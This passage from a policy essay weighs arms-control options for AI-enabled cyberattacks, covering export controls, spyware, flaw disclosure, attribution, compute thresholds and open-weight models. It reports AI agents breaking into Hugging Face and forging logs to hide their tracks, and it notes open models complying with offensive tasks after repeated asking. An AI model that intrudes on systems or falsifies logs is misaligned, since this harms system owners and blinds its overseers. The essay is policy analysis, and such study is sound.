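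A narrower agreement did slightly better. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its own companies. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply by mid-2016. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The deal may have prolonged a lull that had other causes, including reforms in the Chinese army.

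All UN members have endorsed the UN cyber norms, which give victims an agreed standard to cite. Nobody can count the attacks that the norms have prevented. In July 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on the subject, but it has no power to investigate or punish.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to intrusion software in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. It defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take data or change how a program runs. The controls cover the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge used to develop it. The drafters excluded the software itself because the owner of an infected laptop might otherwise have needed a licence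 to take the laptop abroad.

Security researchers objected most to the rule on knowledge. The United States proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Under that version, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign product might have needed a licence to explain it to the maker, and a company with staff in several countries might have needed one for an internal email. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of uncertainty about the rules.

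In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed its controls on software and exempted sharing knowledge to report flaws or respond to incidents. US rules took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work. The 2017 changes met security researchers' main objection, but a dishonest exporter can falsely describe a sale as security research.

How strict licensing is depends on the government that issues the licences. Italy had licensed the surveillance company Hacking Team to export to many countries, and revoked the licence in 2016 only after a leak showed that the company's customers included Sudan. The controls also miss general-purpose tools, such as an AI agent that can write any kind of software, because these are not specially designed for intrusion, even if they are good at it.

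### Commercial spyware

Spyware companies sell governments a complete service that includes exploits, servers and technical support. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to limit the misuse of these products. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed its voluntary code of practice. They pledged to regulate their own agencies' use of commercial hacking tools, control exports and favour responsible suppliers when they buy. Israel, where Pegasus spyware maker NSO Group is based, did not join.

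The United States has used stronger measures. It restricted NSO's access to American technology in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or had been misused abroad. In 2025 an American court ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users. But that year the US immigration agency revived a contract with another spyware maker, Paragon. Most governments want to discipline this industry rather than close it, because they buy from it as well as regulate it.

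Companies are easier to restrain than intelligence agencies because they need banks, staff and foreign customers. The effect of restraining them depends on how many governments could hack without their tools. A small state that cannot pay millions of dollars for an iPhone exploit has to rent one from a company like NSO. If AI makes exploits much cheaper to develop, more of these states could build their own, and the Pall Mall code, which covers commercial tools, would apply to a smaller share of government hacking.

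### Duties to disclose flaws

A government that discovers a software flaw can keep it for spying or tell the software's maker, who will usually fix it for everyone. The United States has a formal process in which agencies weigh the flaw's value against the danger to American computers. That danger became clear in 2017, when someone leaked a National Security Agency exploit and North Korea used it within weeks in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

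The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely others are to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of these flaws each year. A government holding 100 could expect others to find about six of them within a year. That estimate predates AI agents. According to Pesoli and colleagues, in 2026 Mythos found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. Any spy agency that had been saving one of those flaws can no longer rely on it.

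Rules that require companies to disclose security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to China's intelligence service. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, normally within 24 hours. The European rule gives governments less to exploit because it excludes flaws that no one has yet used in an attack.

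Two rivals could agree to disclose a certain number of software flaws each year. Each could check that the disclosed flaws were real, which it could not do with a declared stockpile, but neither would know what the other had kept. States would probably disclose old or minor flaws first. Even so, any honest disclosure is a small act of disarmament, because repairing the flaw disables the tools that depend on it. Software makers would also have to keep up with the repairs. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, but many volunteer projects could not fix that many in a month.

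### The US–China incident channel

In early September 2026, the United States wanted to talk with China about monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to an anonymous source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. China wanted to use the summit to reopen the question of American chip export controls, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Stan (2026), *What the US-China AI talks are really about*.

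China and the US then reached a more modest agreement. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The American statement described "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

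In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not consider it arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI programme.

On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, for the coming talks in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen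 after an alert.

When the leaders met on 19 November, two months after the agreement, the channel was still mostly a promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. Bessent did not mention it either in his 20 November remarks, as reported by AsiaOne, although he warned that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks.

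Rapid notification between governments could still be useful in cases like one from July 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide their tracks. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the American government would have wanted to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Negotiators could require an alert within, say, 24 hours of a developer learning that its system had entered a network in the other country.

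But a government could send the same message to excuse an attack it had ordered. The other side would want to see logs, which might reveal how the AI system works and could be forged. Earlier experience is also discouraging. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use a direct line for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used a related channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. By then, Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

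### Attribution in place of inspection

Since nobody can inspect stockpiles of cyber tools, enforcement depends on attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the code with earlier tools, trace the servers and payments, and consider when the attackers worked and what they wanted. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or access to the attackers' computers.

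The table gives the time between an attack's public discovery and the US government's formal accusation.

| Attack | Discovered | Country accused | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, a film studio | November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
| Viasat | February 2022 | Russia | 75 days |
| SolarWinds, a software supplier to government agencies | December 2020 | Russia | 4 months |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
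| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia | Nearly 8 months |

Technical work causes only part of these delays. American agencies called the SolarWinds intrusion "likely Russian in origin" after about three weeks, but the United States did not formally accuse Russia's foreign intelligence service and announce sanctions until April 2021. Governments often wait for allies to join an accusation. The victim may also discover the attack late. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) cites an average of about 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

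American intelligence agencies grade their judgments as low, moderate or high confidence, and even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. The attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that part of the code was forged, and American prosecutors eventually charged Russian officers. A government may also be sure who was responsible but unable to publish its evidence without exposing an informant or an intercepted line. Attribution is therefore also limited by the trade-off between transparency and security that makes states refuse inspectors.

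To be deterred, an attacker must expect the victim to notice the attack, identify who did it and respond. If the chances of these three steps are 80, 70 and 50 per cent, the chance of punishment is only 28 per cent. That is below the 81 per cent chance of catching cheats that inspectors needed in the earlier example of a cheap weapon.

AI agents remove some of the clues that investigators use to identify an attacker. They work at all hours, can write new code for each target and can avoid the spelling mistakes that might reveal a foreign programmer. The Hugging Face case raises a further difficulty, because investigators may trace an attack to a particular company's system and still find that nobody intended it. But agents can also leave more evidence than people do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude model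 against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic could study the operation because the group used the company's own service. An attacker who ran a model on private computers would leave no such record.

Criminals are a different problem because a state can tolerate or encourage them without giving orders. After a gang shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, in May 2021, Biden said that the hackers were in Russia but that he had no evidence of the government's involvement. In June he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off-limits to attack. Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang in January 2022, but this cooperation ended after the invasion of Ukraine. The UN norm on territory helps here because an accuser only has to prove that Russia knew about a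 gang's attacks and let them continue, not that it directed them.

### How much states would give up

Sceptics think governments value cyber operations too highly to limit them. The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Cybersecurity Treaties: A Skeptical View* (2011) that the main powers had too little common interest, and that the United States was unlikely to make the concessions required in return for promises it could not verify. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers every day, and international law does not generally prohibit spying. Most missile treaties limited weapons that their owners hoped never to fire, but a broad ban on cyber operations would deprive these agencies of information they use constantly.

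Limits on cyberattacks could also push states towards more violent methods. Around 2010 the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges without killing anyone. The most likely alternative was an air strike. Governments that see cyberattacks as a substitute for bombing can reasonably doubt that a ban would make war less destructive.

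These arguments are strong against limits on possession and spying but weaker against rules on particular targets and effects. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2017 that states promise not to corrupt the data of financial institutions. China and the United States would both suffer if banks could no longer trust their records, and the rule would still let both spy on banks. North Korea has much less to lose, so other countries would have to enforce the rule.

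A ban on destructive programs that spread by themselves also has a good chance of success. NotPetya damaged companies far from Ukraine and reportedly reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, so even the attacker's own country has some reason to want a ban. Investigators can tell from recovered code whether a program was built to spread, even before they know who wrote it. States would give up weapons that they cannot aim well but keep more precise ones.

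Power grids are a harder case because armies depend on them too. A rule against attacking them in peacetime might hold if both sides feared retaliation, but it would probably not last once a war began. It would also permit the kind of access that American agencies say Chinese hackers have gained. Negotiators could ban access as well as damage, but the United States would then have to give up its own access. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American operators had placed code inside Russia's grid. Under such a ban, neither country could confirm that the other had removed everything it left behind.

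## Controlling the AI models behind cheap cyberattacks

Inspectors cannot count cyber tools, but they may be able to find the data centres where companies train the AI models behind them. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so governments could try to limit training instead of the tools. But once a model has been trained, anyone who has its weights (the numbers set during training) can copy and run it for far less than it cost to train.

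### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Computing thresholds for AI are usually measured in arithmetic operations used in training, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold for leading models. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 48 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes.

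A trained AI model can be copied onto a portable disk drive. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Running it requires expensive hardware but no special building, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell server as compatible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match leading performance within a year or less.

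Limits on large training runs would not restrict the targeting software in cheap drones. Suppose a small vision model needs 10 billion operations to examine an image and 30 billion to learn from it. Training it with 300 passes through 100,000 images takes 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. One of the chips in the example could do this in under 40 minutes. A threshold low enough to cover this training would also cover student projects.

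### Declaring large training runs

Daley examines a possible agreement between the United States and China on larger models. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. AI laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

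The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was training, but it would not cap that training. Daley thinks both governments might want this if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to share the information. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

The European Union has already required developers, since August 2025, to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can fine a company that hides a training run, but a treaty body would depend on the cooperation of a government that might be hiding one itself.

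### How better monitoring can reduce access

Records of chip use can reveal much more than whether a state is complying. Daley warns that they could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the records with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe can therefore get worse as monitoring improves.

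Daley expects the problem to feed on itself:

1. A state fears espionage and restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restriction leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage.

The nuclear test ban talks offer a partial precedent. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, though experts disagreed about how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of being caught. Nobody has yet tried to monitor AI training under a treaty, so the strength of Daley's feedback loop is unknown. The INF Treaty's missile sensor suggests that negotiators can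 sometimes stop such a loop by agreeing on one narrow measurement.

Daley proposes testing any monitoring system for what he calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A device that reports only whether a run has crossed the threshold comes closer to passing than an hourly log of every chip.

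Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if monitors can keep asking. If they could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the possible size of a run to about a thousandth of the original range. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, as well as the device. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that any system could pass the test against a determined state.

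Monitoring also has to be fast. If a training run takes 90 days and reports arrive every three months, a state could finish the run and copy the model before anyone objected. Daley wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs. He also wants governments to test monitoring methods together before formal talks begin. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

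### What a computing threshold misses

A common estimate of training computation is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text*

GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. It has a 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model of that size used 40 billion parameters per token and learned from 30 trillion tokens (both figures are assumptions), its basic training would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold. A strong hacking model could therefore fall well below the threshold.

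Later training can add a lot to an existing model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base as its June model, GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", the company wrote in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An agreement that counted each training run separately might miss such an upgrade, so drafters should add any later training to the model's original training total.

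More efficient training also weakens a fixed threshold. Moonshot said its training methods for Kimi K3 were about 2.5 times as efficient as those for its predecessor. With a gain of that size, a developer could use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that previously took 10²⁶. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would then cover more companies and, eventually, universities.

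Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. In the AISI tests described earlier, agents got further with a bigger token budget. This required no new training, so a treaty body would have had no training to detect. The extra work is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, well below the undiscounted range given earlier.

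Finally, distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on the stronger model's answers. This usually takes far less computing than developing those abilities from scratch, and it doesn't require the stronger model's weights. But the new model learns only from the answers it gets. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. If so, filters that block answers about exploits may also slow the spread of hacking skills to other models.

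### Securing weights and checking users

A company that keeps its weights private can control who uses the model, unless someone steals them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a company's weights. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the company's network. A thief could send 1.4 terabytes in about three hours over a one-gigabit connection, but would need 13 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the company more time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

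Companies can also check users' identities, filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Some offer their best hacking tools only to people they trust. In August, Z.ai announced a programme that gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

These controls stop working once a company publishes the weights, because users can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. These models often have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a safety evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but complied after the testers asked a few more times.

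### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, which limits what the model knows even after its release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

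Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
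| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining ability, since an exploit is a program. The released model still wrote code very well, coming within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. An attacker could also rerun the model on tasks it failed, or train it further on the missing material.

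Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It met this goal, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the version without the cuts would have scored above it. If the whole industry followed this rule, however, the least careful developer would set the limit for everyone, because each release that broke the rule would raise the level that every other company was allowed to match.

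### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. It would also restrict exports of any large model that meets at least one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. These thresholds come from a Chinese news magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

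The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but is exempt because its weights are public. GLM-5.3's base has only about a third of the threshold number of parameters, though the model might still meet the capability criterion.

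New open-source releases would need a licence, but China plans to grant it automatically. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, have already registered under the interim rules and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media. Public comment closed on 15 November. If the final rules keep these terms, they will mainly restrict private transfers of technology, such as the sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer, and will do much less to stop a foreign attacker from downloading a Chinese model.

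The United States nearly adopted similar rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that exporting the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would require a licence, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. Both governments had practical reasons for the exemption, since export controls cannot stop a file already on thousands of foreign computers.

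Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. AsiaOne reports that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese developers are finding ways around the controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

### What a lag of six to seven months buys

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The figures do not show that the gap has widened since July, because the two groups used different tests and different models (GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, GLM-5.2 for AISI). AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump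 in hacking ability seen in April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Suppose governments froze the hacking ability of the leading closed models but left open-weight developers alone. If those developers kept up their pace, they would reach the frozen level in six to seven months and then pass it. The freeze would last longer if they depended on the leaders for methods or for answers to train on. Roughly,

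*delay in public access = length of the freeze × share of followers' progress that depends on leaders*

A 12-month freeze would delay public access to stronger models by six months if half of the followers' progress depended on the leaders, and not at all if none of it did. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share. To gain more time, governments would also have to limit open releases, which would require China's agreement because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

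Governments could instead let defenders use a new model before everyone else. Their head start would be

*head start = lag − time before defenders get access*

If the lag is six and a half months and companies take six weeks to approve defenders, the defenders have five months to find and fix flaws. Searching would be affordable, since finding 10,000 flaws would cost $4.8 million to $34.5 million at the earlier estimate of $480 to $3,450 per confirmed flaw. Repairs are a bigger constraint. In five months, Mozilla could fix about 2,100 flaws at its April pace, while a volunteer project that manages 20 a month would fix 100.

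Defenders should therefore begin with widely used software and the systems that run infrastructure. They also have to get people to install updates and to disconnect or replace machines that no longer receive them. Publishing a fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers. Software makers can reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after they publish the code.

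The head start ends for good when a comparable open model comes out, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. If researchers later find that the model is more dangerous than its developer thought, they can only warn people. Testing therefore has to happen before release, early enough to act on the results.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap. This goes too far if defenders can repair the most important software in five months. But Uren is right that restrictions on closed models cannot keep these abilities from attackers for long.

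### How restrictions slow repairs

Many defenders object that limits on AI models also make it harder to find and fix software flaws. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. AISI also lists practical advantages of open weights, such as being able to run a model without sending any data to its developer. A power company unwilling to upload its control-system software to a foreign AI service, for example, could check it with an open model on its own computers.

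Misuse filters can block far more requests from defenders than from attackers, because most people who ask about software flaws have legitimate reasons. Suppose a service gets a million requests about software flaws, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others would stop 950 requests from attackers and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each one from an attacker.

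Companies can reduce this problem by loosening the filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. Large security companies can easily prove who they are, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them. China's draft controls on flaw-finding tools could create a similar difficulty for defenders abroad.

The strongest argument for giving defenders early access is that attackers can move faster. An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, whereas defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on millions of machines. Releasing a much stronger hacking model to everyone at once would therefore probably help attackers first. Restricting it for several months makes sense if companies give access to enough defenders, including the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Early access would do less for old programs that nobody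 maintains, because nobody would fix the flaws even if a free model found them all.
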